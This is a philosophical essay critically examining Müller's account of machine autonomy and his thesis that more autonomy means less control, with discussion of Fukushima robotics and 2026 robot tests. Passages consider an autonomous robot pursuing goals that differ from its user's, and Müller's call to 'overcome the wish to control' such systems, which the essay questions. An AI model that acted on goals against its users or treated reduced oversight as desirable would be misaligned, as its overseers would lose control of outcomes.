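# Vincent C. Müller on autonomy and control in artificial cognitive systems

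## The 2012 paper and its definition of autonomy

Vincent C. Müller is a philosopher who works on the theory and ethics of artificial intelligence. He now directs the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, according to the centre's page *Prof. Dr. Vincent Cornelius Müller*; in 2012 he held posts at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and at Oxford. Müller's *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments* (2012), a four-page paper in the journal *Cognitive Computation*, examines how much independence a machine needs from the people who build and use it, and what those people give up and gain in return when it has that independence.

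Müller calls the paper a "brief personal report" on a meeting in Groningen in October 2011, which he organised with Tjeerd Andringa. The meeting was part of EUCogII, an EU-funded network of several hundred European researchers. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the network was set up because research on artificial cognitive systems was fragmented and had no clear agenda. Members were supposed to step back from their daily work and think about aims and methods. That origin helps explain why the paper moves fast and leaves many obvious objections unanswered.

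Müller left Groningen with three theses. First, autonomy is relative and a matter of degree. Second, artificial systems must become more autonomous from their makers and users if they are to become more intelligent and cope with the real world. Third, this greater autonomy means less control over the system but better interaction with it. The second and third theses both depend on how autonomy is defined.

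### Flexibility first

"Cognitive system" was a category for research funding before it became a philosophical one. The EU's call for proposals, reproduced in Tolmie's *3DVisA Network Development Activities*, asked for artificial systems that achieve general goals largely unsupervised and adapt to changing requirements without being reprogrammed from outside. In a keynote for ERCIM News' *Intelligent and Cognitive Systems* (2011), Hans-Georg Stork of the European Commission wrote that machines that work close to people and regularly meet novelty, uncertainty and change have to reason and learn about their surroundings, and that some of them need "at least limited autonomy".

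Müller distinguishes cognitive systems by their flexibility in pursuing goals, and he treats planning as only one way to achieve it. He contrasts this with traditional programming, in which the programmer tries to foresee what the sensors will report and supplies a response. Engineers often work with probabilities because sensors are imperfect, but Müller thinks the basic setup stays the same. The extreme case is a lookup table, which lists a finite number of states of the environment and an action for each. Such a table is a script, meaning that its maker has fixed the responses in advance. Müller adds that a script with enough interacting factors can still surprise its makers, so surprising behaviour does not prove flexibility.

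At another extreme, he places a system that processes no information and responds to its environment only through features such as its shape. Although nobody has scripted it, it is just as inflexible as a scripted system. Müller wants a whole system, body and algorithms together, whose features make success more likely even in environments that nobody anticipated.

He also declines to describe flexibility as skill in "action selection". That phrase comes from a picture of the mind in which an agent builds a model, makes a plan and then acts, and Müller thinks this picture leaves out much intelligent behaviour. A slug or a cockroach, for example, does not seem to choose among actions. His artificial example is the passive dynamic walker, a set of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope without selecting each step. It has no motor or computer, and moves by gravity and the swing of its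 own limbs.

The walker is a good example of orderly behaviour without action selection, but it has little flexibility. It would fall over on a staircase, and a machine that works by its shape alone is very near the inflexible extreme that Müller has just described. The example therefore supports only his complaint about action selection.

### From "by itself" to "without input from Y"

Müller says that flexibility requires autonomy, which he first approximates as a system's ability to respond to its environment "by itself", without a prior script. This fits the Greek roots of the word, which mean giving oneself one's own law. But outside causes act on every system constantly, and it may not even be clear where the system ends and the outside begins. No system would therefore count as autonomous if "by itself" meant free of outside influence.

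Control engineers have a more usable notion. They measure autonomy by how much the user interferes, on a scale from full user control to control by nobody, and some systems move along this scale as needed. Müller's initial definition also allows for autonomy from parties other than the user. On this definition, X counts as autonomous from Y exactly when it pursues its goals without input from Y, where Y may be the user, the maker or somebody else.

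He then refines this by adding that autonomy comes in degrees, because input does, and that it often helps to specify the type of input or ability in question. For example, a delivery robot might find its way through a building unaided but need a person to tell it which parcel to carry. It would then be autonomous from that person in spatial orientation but dependent on them for its choice of errand.

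Müller concludes from biological examples that X and Y must both be agents. Very young animals are often less autonomous than adults. A plant living in symbiosis with another plant has reduced autonomy, and so has a microorganism inside a larger organism, but an animal that depends on one particular cave is no less autonomous for it. Müller presents the restriction as how he would use the word and gives little argument for it, but a reason is easy to supply. Without it, every creature that breathes would be less autonomous because it depends on air, and the concept would no longer pick out the independence from makers and users that he is after.

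The biological examples raise problems, though. If plants and microorganisms are agents, very little is required for agency. A symbiotic partner also typically provides food or shelter rather than instructions, so "input" here has to include material support. In the rest of the paper, it reads much more like direction about what to do. Müller never defines the word, and most of the difficulties with his definition come from this omission.

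### Setting one's own goals

Many people would object that this approach misses the point, because a system is autonomous to the degree that it sets its own goals. Müller answers that goal-setting always has causes and always happens within the limits of the system's design. The same is true of people. When they decide to change their goals, they judge their present goals by higher-order ones, and we still say that they have free will.

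He relies here on Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel the craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. Frankfurt thinks that no animal other than humans can have such second-order desires. On his account, free will is having the will one wants to have. Speaks (2009), in *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will*, points out that this does not require the will to be uncaused, since it could be causally determined that a person is free to want what he or she wants to want.

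Müller infers that setting goals is just a further degree of autonomy, a form of pursuing higher-order goals. Frankfurt seems to support this inference only in part.

"Higher-order goal" can mean two things. A chess program that gives up on capturing a bishop because the capture would lose the game has revised a lesser goal to serve a larger one. It can do this without having any attitude towards its own goals, whereas Frankfurt's physician does have such an attitude. If Müller means the chess program's kind of revision, then goal-setting is continuous with ordinary goal pursuit, but Frankfurt is not talking about that kind. If he means the physician's kind, the step from pursuing goals to evaluating them looks like more than a difference of degree.

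The other difficulty is that Frankfurt's theory concerns the relations among one agent's desires, whereas Müller's concerns relations between agents. Frankfurt can explain how a goal with causes can still be the agent's own, but he does not show that X is autonomous *from Y* when Y installed the goal. An agent might rationally revise all its goals in light of one supreme goal that its maker gave it. On Frankfurt's theory, that agent may be perfectly self-governing even though everything that guides it comes from its maker.

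In the tradition of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, only living, self-producing systems can truly have goals. Müller allows that this might set an outer limit, with some degrees of autonomy open only to living things, but he advises against building "this ideology" into an initial understanding of autonomy. He adds that any system has several goals, often at several levels of description. In his final definition, X and Y are both agents, and the less input X gets from Y in pursuing its goals, the more autonomous it is from Y.

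### Three machines

Three simple cases show where the definition works and where it needs supplementing. Müller does not apply the definition to particular machines, so these cases are not his.

The definition correctly implies that a robot steered continuously from a distance has almost no autonomy from its operator, because the operator's input never stops. If the robot keeps its own balance while the operator picks the route, it is autonomous in balance and dependent in navigation, which also seems right.

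Suppose a factory robot welds the same seam all day without instructions. It pursues its goal without input from its user, so it is fully autonomous from its user. If input means only what arrives during operation, it is fully autonomous from its maker as well. Müller can't want this result, because he began by defining autonomy as responding without a script, and this robot only follows a script. He also can't reply that the robot has no goals and so falls outside the definition, since he has just said that any system has several.

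Thórisson and Helgasson (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, avoid the problem by separating autonomy from automation. A washing machine that someone has started is merely automatic, and they suggest that even a car that drives itself from Boston to San Francisco might be too. They define an autonomous system as one that copes with unforeseen variation in its task and environment by learning, and gets better at its high-level goals over time. The welding robot does not meet this definition. But this concept differs from Müller's, since it requires learning and makes no reference to a Y. If Müller wants to keep his own concept, he has to count the script itself as input that the maker gave in advance.

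That resolves this case but creates a problem for another, in which a company has trained a software agent on a great deal of data and feedback. A user tells the agent to find and repair a fault in a program, then leaves it alone. The agent is highly autonomous from the user, who supplied one goal and let it work out the rest. Its autonomy from the company is less clear, because if a script is early input, training seems to be early input too, and there was an enormous amount of it.

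If everything a maker does to shape a system counts as input, then the trained agent is no more autonomous from its maker than the welding robot, and children likewise never become autonomous from their teachers. Müller's second thesis, that intelligent systems must become more autonomous from their makers, would then be close to impossible to satisfy.

A better reading is that input counts to the extent that it determines what X does in a given situation. The welder's programmer determined every movement, while the company that trained the software agent gave it the ability to repair faults without determining how it would repair this one. Müller's contrast between supplying responses and supplying features that make success more probable supports this reading. It also allows a single system to be more autonomous in some situations than in others. If the company trained the agent until it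 refused a certain request every time, the agent is effectively following a script when it receives that request.

This is probably the most charitable version of the definition, but it makes the distinction depend on a system's history. Once training stops, a neural network is also a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs (or to probabilities of outputs), and in principle somebody could write it out as an enormous lookup table. So nobody can tell a script from a trained skill by the mapping alone. The difference is whether the maker chose the response or only the process that produced it. Müller's surprising script becomes a borderline case, because its author chose every rule but not what the rules did in combination.

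Philosophers of human autonomy disagree about upbringing in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on theories like Frankfurt's, the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes makes no difference to her autonomy. On theories that stress the capacity to reason, however, a person whose education destroyed her ability to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers". The second group offers a useful amendment to Müller: the amount of training may matter less than whether the trained system can still revise what it learned.

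### Goals of one's own

Later in 2012 Müller endorsed a more demanding position. *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Gomila and Müller, 2012) sets out a research agenda for the EUCogII community; the final draft appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2025. The paper defines a cognitive system as one that learns from individual experience and uses what it has learned flexibly to achieve its own goals. This definition excludes reflex-like systems and systems that come fully equipped with knowledge. It also excludes the passive walker, because a body shape tuned by evolution doesn't count as knowledge in the paper's sense.

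They equate autonomy with the last part of the definition, having one's own goals. This requires internal motivation and a sense of value "for the system". It also requires self-monitoring, so that the system can detect its own errors by checking whether its behaviour matches its intention and whether it carried out the behaviour as intended. They describe progress as moving from systems with externally imposed goals, to systems that choose among goals specified beforehand, to systems that develop new goals and resolve conflicts among their motives.

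The welder does not reach even the lowest level of this scale. The software agent ranks near the bottom because the user set its goal, although it may handle environments that nobody specified. Gomila and Müller say that learning from data labelled by people can count as a passive form of social learning. This makes training more like teaching than scripting.

Gomila and Müller cite the earlier paper for the claim that autonomy comes in degrees, as if the two accounts were the same, but they differ. A toddler has plenty of internal motivation and gets input from its parents all day, so it scores high on having its own goals and low on autonomy from its parents. The software agent shows the reverse pattern. Gomila and Müller also refuse to make biology part of the definition of a cognitive system, because this would beg the question against artificial ones. Yet their "full-blown agent" needs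 self-organisation and self-sustaining processes that keep it in balance with its environment, which they call "still very far from current technology". Much of what Müller had set aside as ideology thus returns as a condition for the highest degree of autonomy. The thinner, relational notion is the one that matters for his argument about control, because a machine can escape its user's control without having any goals of its own in the richer sense.

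### Freedom from interference

In *Relational Approaches to Autonomous Systems Ethics*, Moffat (2023) criticizes a family of definitions that includes Müller's thinner notion, though without citing him. Moffat calls this notion "negative autonomy", on which a system is autonomous insofar as nobody interferes with it. Moffat objects, among other things, that such a definition doesn't specify what the system will or should do. This is true of Müller's definition but hardly a fault, since a measure of independence need not also measure good conduct.

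Moffat's other objection is stronger. It holds that no machine is truly autonomous in the negative sense, because building a system that runs without interference, and keeping it running, requires constant monitoring, modification and updating of many connected systems. Moffat instead proposes "relational autonomy", a term from feminist philosophy for the idea that selves exist only through their connections to others and dependence on them. This is easy to confuse with Müller's autonomy, which is relational in the logician's sense because it always holds between an X and a Y, and which measures the absence of a contribution from Y.

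Müller can accept part of this. He never claimed that any system is autonomous without qualification, and a technician who visits once a month lowers the degree only a little. But how much outside help lowers autonomy depends on what counts as input. If input means only direction, or telling a system what to do, then replacing a battery isn't input, and no amount of the maintenance Moffat describes reduces the machine's autonomy. The example of the symbiotic plant suggests that input also includes material support, in which case a robot that steers itself well is still far from autonomous, because people supply its power, parts and repairs. The cave example doesn't resolve this, because a cave needs no upkeep, whereas the surroundings that keep a robot going are largely the work of other agents. Müller does best to give up the plant example and count only direction as input.

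## Why open environments call for autonomy

The argument that Müller builds on his definition of autonomy takes up barely two paragraphs of the paper. He doesn't number its steps, but they come to this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to pursue one's goals successfully.
2. A script brings success only in conditions that its maker anticipated.
3. People can anticipate real-world environments only to a very small degree.
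4. So a machine that succeeds in the real world, and is in that sense intelligent, must be strongly autonomous from its maker and its user.

Müller says that autonomy is useful only where nobody has fully anticipated the environment, and he does not think that more autonomy always means more intelligence. Where a maker has foreseen everything, a script is enough, and a welding robot would gain nothing by improvising. His examples of predictable environments are simulations, which he calls totally controlled, and factories, which he calls highly controlled. In the real world, he considers autonomy "the crucial feature" of intelligence, together with the ability to make good use of the surroundings and of other agents. He adds that this ability also requires autonomy, because nobody can specify in advance what there will be to use.

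### Why scripts run out

The lookup table, Müller's extreme case of a script, illustrates the second premise most clearly. Suppose a robot's maker describes each scene by 40 yes-or-no features, such as whether the door is open or the floor is wet. Each feature doubles the number of possible scenes, so a table with one row per scene needs 2^40 rows, or about 1.1 trillion. Filling in one row per second without a break would take about 35,000 years. If the right action also depends on the previous scene, the table needs a row for every pair of scenes, or about 1.2 × 10^24 rows. And 40 features is very few, since even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white picture has 100.

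This arithmetic rules out lookup tables, but it is much less of a problem for scripts in general, because a programmer can cover many rows with one rule. The rule "if somebody is in the way, stop" fills in half of the table, about 550 billion rows. Chess programs handle far more positions than anyone could list, because a short set of rules generates them all. So the number of situations alone can't support the second premise.

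It rests better on the table's columns. The maker includes columns only for features he or she thought of. Suppose the robot enters a building where part of the floor has rotted, and no column records whether a floor will bear weight. A sound floor and a rotten one then share a row, and if the instruction in that row is to cross, the robot will sooner or later fall through. Adding rows or writing cleverer rules about the same 40 features doesn't help. Neither does using probabilities, since somebody has to think of a state before assigning a probability to it. A careful maker can add a catch-all rule, such as "if anything looks odd, stop and call for help". That is often sensible, but a robot that stops hasn't completed its task, and a call for help brings in the user.

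How much a maker can anticipate varies a lot from place to place, as Müller later conceded about roads. In *Is Embodied Intelligence a Necessity for Flexible, Adaptive Thinking?*, an interview with Faggella, he said that there is a limit to the kinds of things one would usually expect to happen on a road. A large enough database of them might therefore let programmers handle driving, at least in an environment "of a given complexity". The concession matters because a public road is clearly a real-world environment. It doesn't refute the third premise, since what one would *usually* expect leaves out the rare events that cause many of the worst failures. But it does make the premise a matter of degree, because the need for autonomy grows with the share of important events that the maker's list leaves out, and in some real places that share may be small.

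### Tasks and environments

Müller also presents the argument as a graph, with task complexity on the horizontal axis and environmental complexity on the vertical axis. Classical robots are near the bottom and have been spreading to the right, because they perform increasingly complex tasks in simple environments. Animals are high up on the left, since they do simpler things in complex environments. Humans are extremely adaptable, and for certain tasks they are also fairly far to the right. Müller still calls them "faulty beings", the philosopher Arnold Gehlen's phrase, because some animal outperforms them at nearly everything except higher cognition. Artificial cognitive systems are supposed to move machines up the graph, and machines need more autonomy as their environment becomes more complex.

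Müller's argument depends on how much of the environment is unspecified, which the vertical axis doesn't quite measure. He writes of "complex unspecified environments" as if complexity and lack of specification came together, but they can occur separately. Chess is very complex, yet its rules specify it completely. A dark cellar containing only a chair is simple, but it is unspecified if the robot's maker doesn't know what is in it. If the axis measured how much of the environment the maker had failed to foresee, a chess program would stay at the bottom and a robot exploring the cellar would move up.

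On that reading, animals are less impressive examples than they seem. A lizard copes with a desert where its ancestors lived for a very long time, but it would probably die within days in Norway. Its success at home is little evidence of how it would do somewhere unfamiliar. Humans are better examples of what Müller has in mind, because they have settled both in deserts and in Norway.

### What the maker can't foresee and the user can see

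The second and third premises are both about what somebody knows beforehand, so they support autonomy from the maker, who has to write the script before the machine is deployed. A user may know no more than the maker at that point, but she can watch through the machine's cameras and tell it what to do as situations arise. A bomb-disposal robot can work this way in an unmapped house, with almost no autonomy from its operator.

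Müller writes that a machine must be autonomous to be "successful or intelligent", and he treats these as the same thing in his first premise. But a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot can succeed without being intelligent. He could reply that the success belongs to the operator, whose intelligence chooses the actions, and that the robot is hardly pursuing goals at all. That seems fair, and it preserves his conclusion that an intelligent machine must be autonomous. But so far, someone who only wants the bomb made safe has no reason to want an intelligent machine.

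The argument from open environments to autonomy from the user also needs the premise that the user can't supply the missing input quickly or well enough. This is often true. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, and nobody can correct a walking robot's balance many times a second. The robot may also sense things that never show up on the operator's screen. But these are facts about the link between the user and the machine, and they can be true or false in familiar and unknown environments alike.

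### Inside the Fukushima reactors

Müller's example is the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, when fuel melted in three reactors after a tsunami. He writes that one major reason for the disaster, and for the poor response to it, was the lack of autonomous and therefore flexible systems. He says no robot of the time could deal with the inside of a reactor unless people could specify in advance what it was like.

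Since then, people have sent in machines and steered them. Marcus (2026), in *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris*, reports that an investigation in 2019 found some deposits that a machine could grasp and move, and others that looked much harder. Thirteen years after the accident, a remotely operated device brought out a piece of debris about the size of a grain of rice. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds by October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). That month it put a robotic arm into reactor No. 2 to take pictures and cut away rails and cables with water jets, and it expected the work to take about half a year. Jin (2026), in *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»*, describes the arm as a 22-metre remote manipulator.

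Müller was right that nobody could have written a script for this interior. More than fifteen years after the accident, TEPCO is still collecting images so that it can design its next equipment. But the debris that has come out came out under remote control, so the unknown interior did not make autonomy from the user necessary. (The machines may still have done some things automatically, such as holding a joint steady.)

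The slow progress, only 0.9 grams, fits Müller's diagnosis but does little to confirm it. Autonomous robots might have done better, but they would also have had to get past the rails and cables and would have faced the same radiation.

The use of remote control at the plant doesn't depend on how open the environment is. In June 2026 TEPCO began to empty the No. 2 reactor's fuel pool with a remotely controlled crane. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) gives the pool's exact contents as 587 spent and 28 unused fuel assemblies. TEPCO operates the crane remotely because radiation makes it hard for workers to stay nearby for long.

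*日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026) reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO planned to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 on using AI that controls robots autonomously, for work such as removing debris at Fukushima. Müller had expected this sooner. For his remark on Fukushima, he cites only a magazine article he co-wrote in May 2011, whose subtitle said that artificial cognitive systems would "soon" play a greater role in such problems.

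Müller's claim that the lack of autonomous systems helped to *cause* the disaster is weaker still. A robot that can cope with a wrecked reactor is useful after the accident, and he doesn't explain what it would have done beforehand.

### Robots in 2026

In 2012, Müller could say that robots worked well only in places people had arranged for them. That is no longer quite true, but how much has changed depends on how open the new test environments really are.

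In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots running the model sorted loose metal brackets into set containers with 96% success in a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robots took the brackets from bulk bins in the order that the production line required, and the company did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they lasted.

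This environment was open in one respect. The loose brackets lay at every angle, so a programmer couldn't fix the hand's movements in advance. Nearly everything else was known, including the parts, the containers and the order. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says the model can complete "unexpected, changeable, and complex tasks". The Mercedes trial is good evidence that the model can handle irregular positions, but little evidence that it can handle unexpected tasks.

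The tests in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) varied much more. The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times in different scenes and kept only its notes and code. It was then tested in ten new scenes, which changed the room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody to play or the height of the shelf. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model failed nearly every attempt to load the dishwasher. Together they put five dishes in the rack over 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

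Müller would presumably point out that a simulation is a totally controlled environment. That was true for Artificial Analysis, which chose what could vary and by how much, but OpenAI had not scripted the model's behaviour for those rooms. Openness, like autonomy, is relative, since one party may have designed a place that another has never seen. The rooms varied for all ten tasks, so the gap between the abacus and the laundry probably has more to do with the horizontal axis of Müller's graph than with the vertical one. The best model could often handle a new room, but none of the models could handle a pile of clothes.

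### Training and learning on the job

Results like these suggest that a maker may not have to foresee an environment at all. If the training is varied enough, most new situations will resemble some mixture of old ones, and the system can work out a response that nobody chose for it. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the results astonishingly good after five iterations. It is hard to describe a language model painting a bridge as following a script, although this is a single demonstration by an employee of the maker, and if he corrected the model between attempts, his input deserves some of the credit.

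Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) present the contrary case in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, arguing that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once their makers have released them. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and she switches among these by herself. Engineers make such choices for an AI model during training. If the model then proves badly suited to its surroundings, experts have to collect new data and train it again.

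They also don't think more training data can solve this. There are always more rare cases than a training set can include, and the world keeps changing after training ends. They propose a system that learns by watching and by acting, with a controller that switches between the two in response to signals such as its own prediction errors. They call this a blueprint, and much of it remains to be built.

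Their complaint is about the model itself, which stays fixed after release. Artificial Analysis tested models together with the files they had written during practice, and that combination can carry information from one scene to the next. Müller thought that a system's boundaries might be impossible to specify, so he has no obvious reason to exclude the files from the system. But notes help only if the model already has the skills to use them, and five rounds of practice at the laundry task didn't get any socks into the machine.

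How much this matters to Müller's argument depends on how long the machine has to work without its maker. A broadly trained model can work in an unfamiliar room for an afternoon without help from the company that built it. Over several years, though, the tools, products and people around it will change. If it can't learn from those changes, the company has to retrain it, which counts as input from the maker. Müller starts his paper by quoting a conference theme whose goal was systems that succeed in environments that "change continuously". A model that learns nothing after its release doesn't meet that standard for long, even if it needs no help at first.

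## Why more autonomy means less control, and what Müller offers instead

Müller defines autonomy as independence from other agents, in particular from a system's maker and user, and infers in one sentence that "more autonomy implies less control". The inference needs an unstated premise, that makers and users control a system by giving it input. With that premise the conclusion is close to trivial, because giving a system less input is then the same as controlling it less.

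"Less steering" could still mean either that somebody steers less or that they have less power to steer. Suppose a learner drives across town while the instructor sits silently with a foot over a second brake pedal and never presses it. The learner gets no input, so on Müller's definition he is fully autonomous from the instructor for that trip, even though the instructor could have stopped the car at any moment. More autonomy therefore means, by definition, that somebody actually steers the system less, but their power to steer it may stay the same if the maker includes a way to intervene.

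### Fewer decisions, better results

People who want control over a machine usually care more about getting the result they want than about steering it. Control over outcomes is the ability to ensure that result, by whatever means. An example with invented numbers shows how it can differ from control by input.

Suppose an operator uses a robot to clear rubbish from storerooms and leave everything else in place. With her old robot, she makes 100 decisions per job. She sees the room through a poor camera, so each decision has a 99% chance of being the one she would want on a closer look, and a single wrong one spoils the job. If the errors are independent, about 37% of jobs (0.99^100) end as she wishes.

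Her new robot asks her for 5 decisions and makes the other 95 itself, each with a 99.9% chance of being what she would want. The share of good jobs is now 0.99^5 × 0.999^95, or about 86%. She makes 95% fewer decisions, and more than twice as many jobs end as she wishes. This depends entirely on the robot's decisions matching her wishes more often than her own do. If they matched 99% of the time, the share of good jobs would return to 37%, and at 98% it would fall to 14%.

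Suppose the robot's skill and her input stay the same, but its goal changes to freeing as much floor space as possible. In 40 storerooms out of 100, this goal matches what she wants. In the other 60, the robot throws out something bulky that she would keep and that none of her five decisions covers. Only about 35% of jobs now end as she wishes, slightly fewer than with the old robot. More skill hardly helps, since even a robot that pursued floor space without error would only raise this to 38%.

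Even 86% doesn't prove that she has control. A farmer may get rain whenever he wants it for a whole summer without controlling the weather. Suppose the operator decides next week that she wants to keep old chairs after all. If she can make the robot keep them, she controls that outcome, but if the robot's earlier choices merely happened to match what she wanted, she was only lucky.

By Müller's definition, a more autonomous system is steered less. Finding out whether its users also lose control over outcomes requires evidence about the particular machine's skill, its goals and how it responds when people change their minds. Müller's phrase "less control" covers both claims, but his definition supports only the one about steering.

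### The costs Müller admits

Müller concedes that the loss of control seems bad for the system's performance and for avoiding undesired behaviour, and that the system will also be less predictable.

Müller's claim that autonomy reduces performance fits badly with the rest of his paper. If machines need autonomy to succeed in open environments, it ought to improve their performance there. An autonomous machine might do worse in places its maker fully foresaw, or it might perform well at a goal that isn't the user's, like the robot that frees floor space. Müller could have used his own argument about open environments to answer this objection, but he doesn't.

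Unpredictability is harder for Müller to explain away. In a paper from later that year, Gomila and Müller write that using knowledge flexibly in an uncertain world may ultimately require unpredictable behaviour. They admit that this conflicts with engineers' demand that artificial systems be robust and reliable for the sake of safety, and they don't resolve the conflict.

Part of the conflict between autonomy and control disappears if we distinguish the result a machine produces from how it gets there. A taxi passenger may be unable to predict the turns but still be confident of reaching the station. Similarly, an engineer might be able to use a flexible machine if she needs the same result every time, but not if she needs the same movements. However, the passenger is confident because she knows the driver wants to take her to the station, and a machine's user may not have equivalent knowledge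 about the machine.

### Resistance in a corridor

Müller replies that better interaction outweighs these costs. The theory behind this claim comes from *Interaction and Resistance* (2011), which grew out of a talk he gave at a summer school on human-computer interaction. He warned that he was an outsider to the field and called his talk a case of "the blind talking about color".

Müller thought that the field still assumed fairly intelligent humans and very stupid computers, and so looked for better ways for the humans to tell the computers what to do. He wanted researchers to treat human-computer interaction as interaction between two agents. For that, "just the data" about the other agent's movements is not enough. He borrowed an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which the same quick closing of an eye may be a twitch or a wink, and only a description that includes a purpose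 can distinguish them.

Müller suggests that we recognise another agent's purposes largely through resistance, when the agent's pursuit of its goals gets in the way of ours. His main example is two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. They can follow a rule such as "walk on the right", or they can negotiate, but each has to grasp what the other intends. He thinks he is more likely to collide with a very polite person who keeps trying to get out of his way than with a "bullish" one who makes their own direction clear. He would also rather have a colleague who takes initiative and remembers what he forgets than one who carries out orders to the letter.

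Humans are already good at treating things as agents. They learn to attribute mental states to others at around age four, and later attribute intentions to cars and navigation systems too. In the 2012 paper, Müller infers that treating an autonomous system as an agent will be a lot easier than controlling it technically. He concludes that we must "overcome the wish to control" such systems and start interacting with them.

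### What supports "outweighed"?

The paper claims that one side outweighs the other without measuring either, and it is unclear what common scale could be used to compare them. Being easy to deal with might make up for some lost performance in a museum guide, but hardly in a machine that moves radioactive fuel. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, since the user gets the pleasant partner while the damage may be to someone else's property.

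The corridor example supports less than Müller needs. The bullish walker is easy to deal with because he is predictable, and Müller expects autonomy to reduce predictability. He is also easy to deal with because I step aside, and I give up little by doing so in a corridor, where we can both get what we want. If only one of us could get through, I would understand his intentions just as well and would still lose.

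Müller uses one word for two kinds of resistance. His good colleague objects to my instructions because she wants what I want and has noticed that I forgot something, while the robot that throws out the bulky furniture resists what I want. Only the colleague's kind of resistance makes up for a loss of control. I may not even be able to tell from the resistance which kind it is, since Müller says that recognising intelligence requires recognising *that* an agent has goals, but not necessarily which ones.

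His earlier paper also gives reason to doubt that better interaction requires giving up control. He says that even systems with no cognition can offer useful resistance, such as a list on a screen that keeps scrolling after a push, as if it had weight. Users give up no control to such a list. Current software often works in a similar way. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) says that AI systems for creative work frequently show users a draft to react to, where older interfaces would have required a full specification. The draft has no goals of its own, but it gives users something to push against, and their reactions serve as input. According to the same paper, systems often do this even when users already know exactly what they want, though a way to say it would serve those users better.

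### Minds that grow stranger

Müller and Alexander Riegler agree that people will be unable to instruct highly autonomous machines. But Riegler had already argued, in *The paradox of autonomy*, that interaction will break down as well, which is nearly the opposite of Müller's view.

He distinguishes a machine that finds its own subgoals while pursuing a goal people gave it, such as a robotic lawn mower, from one that develops its own laws of behaviour. Designers judge a machine by its output, such as how well the grass is cut, but an animal acts to control its own input. It drinks only to stop being thirsty. Riegler thinks truly autonomous machines would be like animals in this respect, with the added difficulty that they share neither our bodies nor our evolutionary history. An instruction would then trigger some change in the machine without determining which change.

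We also couldn't easily work out such a machine's goals by watching it. Riegler imagines a box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four outputs. Each of the 16 combinations of input and internal state can lead to any of the four outputs, so there are 4^16, or about 4 billion, ways to wire the box. An observer who sees only its behaviour has to choose among them. In practice, he says, people simplify by projecting themselves onto the machine, a skill that Müller counts on but Riegler considers a source of error.

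The calculation proves less than it seems to. Brains have vastly more possible configurations than this box, yet people predict one another well enough to share a road because they don't consider every configuration equally likely. They can predict other species too. Riegler himself cites domestication as evidence that people can direct autonomous creatures whose minds differ from theirs. But he adds that, by one count, only 14 of 148 candidate mammal species were ever domesticated, and that all of them are much more closely related to us than any machine is. Some of his evidence is out of date, such as the claim that translation programs can't handle poems. Today's systems learn from human language, which makes them far less alien in conversation than he expected. That doesn't show that their goals are equally familiar, and fluent conversation could make unfamiliar goals seem familiar.

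A footnote in Müller's own paper supports Riegler's point here. Müller writes that inexperienced people are easier to predict because they follow rules, while experts break them. If the same holds for machines, interacting with them should get harder as they become more capable.

### Experiments with visible goals

If people deal with agents by reading their goals, then displaying a robot's goals should help. In *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*, Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study in which participants interacted with the robot Pepper, to see whether visualising its goals and behaviour changed how they perceived it. According to a slide in co-author Joanna Bryson's *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, transparency increased people's understanding of the robot, lowered its perceived autonomy and increased their sense of "human control".

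If this is right, it counts against Müller's trade-off, because people both understood the robot better and felt more in control of it. But the evidence is thin. The abstract calls the findings preliminary and doesn't give the number of participants. It also reports that users may rate a robot's *agency* higher when the robot displays its goals. This is compatible with Bryson's slide, since a robot might seem more like an agent yet less independent, but it isn't obviously the same result. The study also measured impressions, and a display can make people feel in control without giving them any new way to influence the robot.

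Other experiments show how hard it is to generalise. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, people debated a moral dilemma with a robot. Extra information on a screen made the robot seem more competent but did not change how much warmth or mind they saw in it. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues came closer to Müller's claim in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, where they varied how autonomous a Pepper robot appeared. This affected how sincere people found the robot but did not significantly change other ratings.

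Treating a machine as an agent may also lead people to resent its mistakes. A Drexel University experiment, described in humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, found that a robot's errors reduced people's trust whether or not it used social gestures. Exploratory results suggested that people took the expressive robot's mistakes more like personal wrongs than technical faults.

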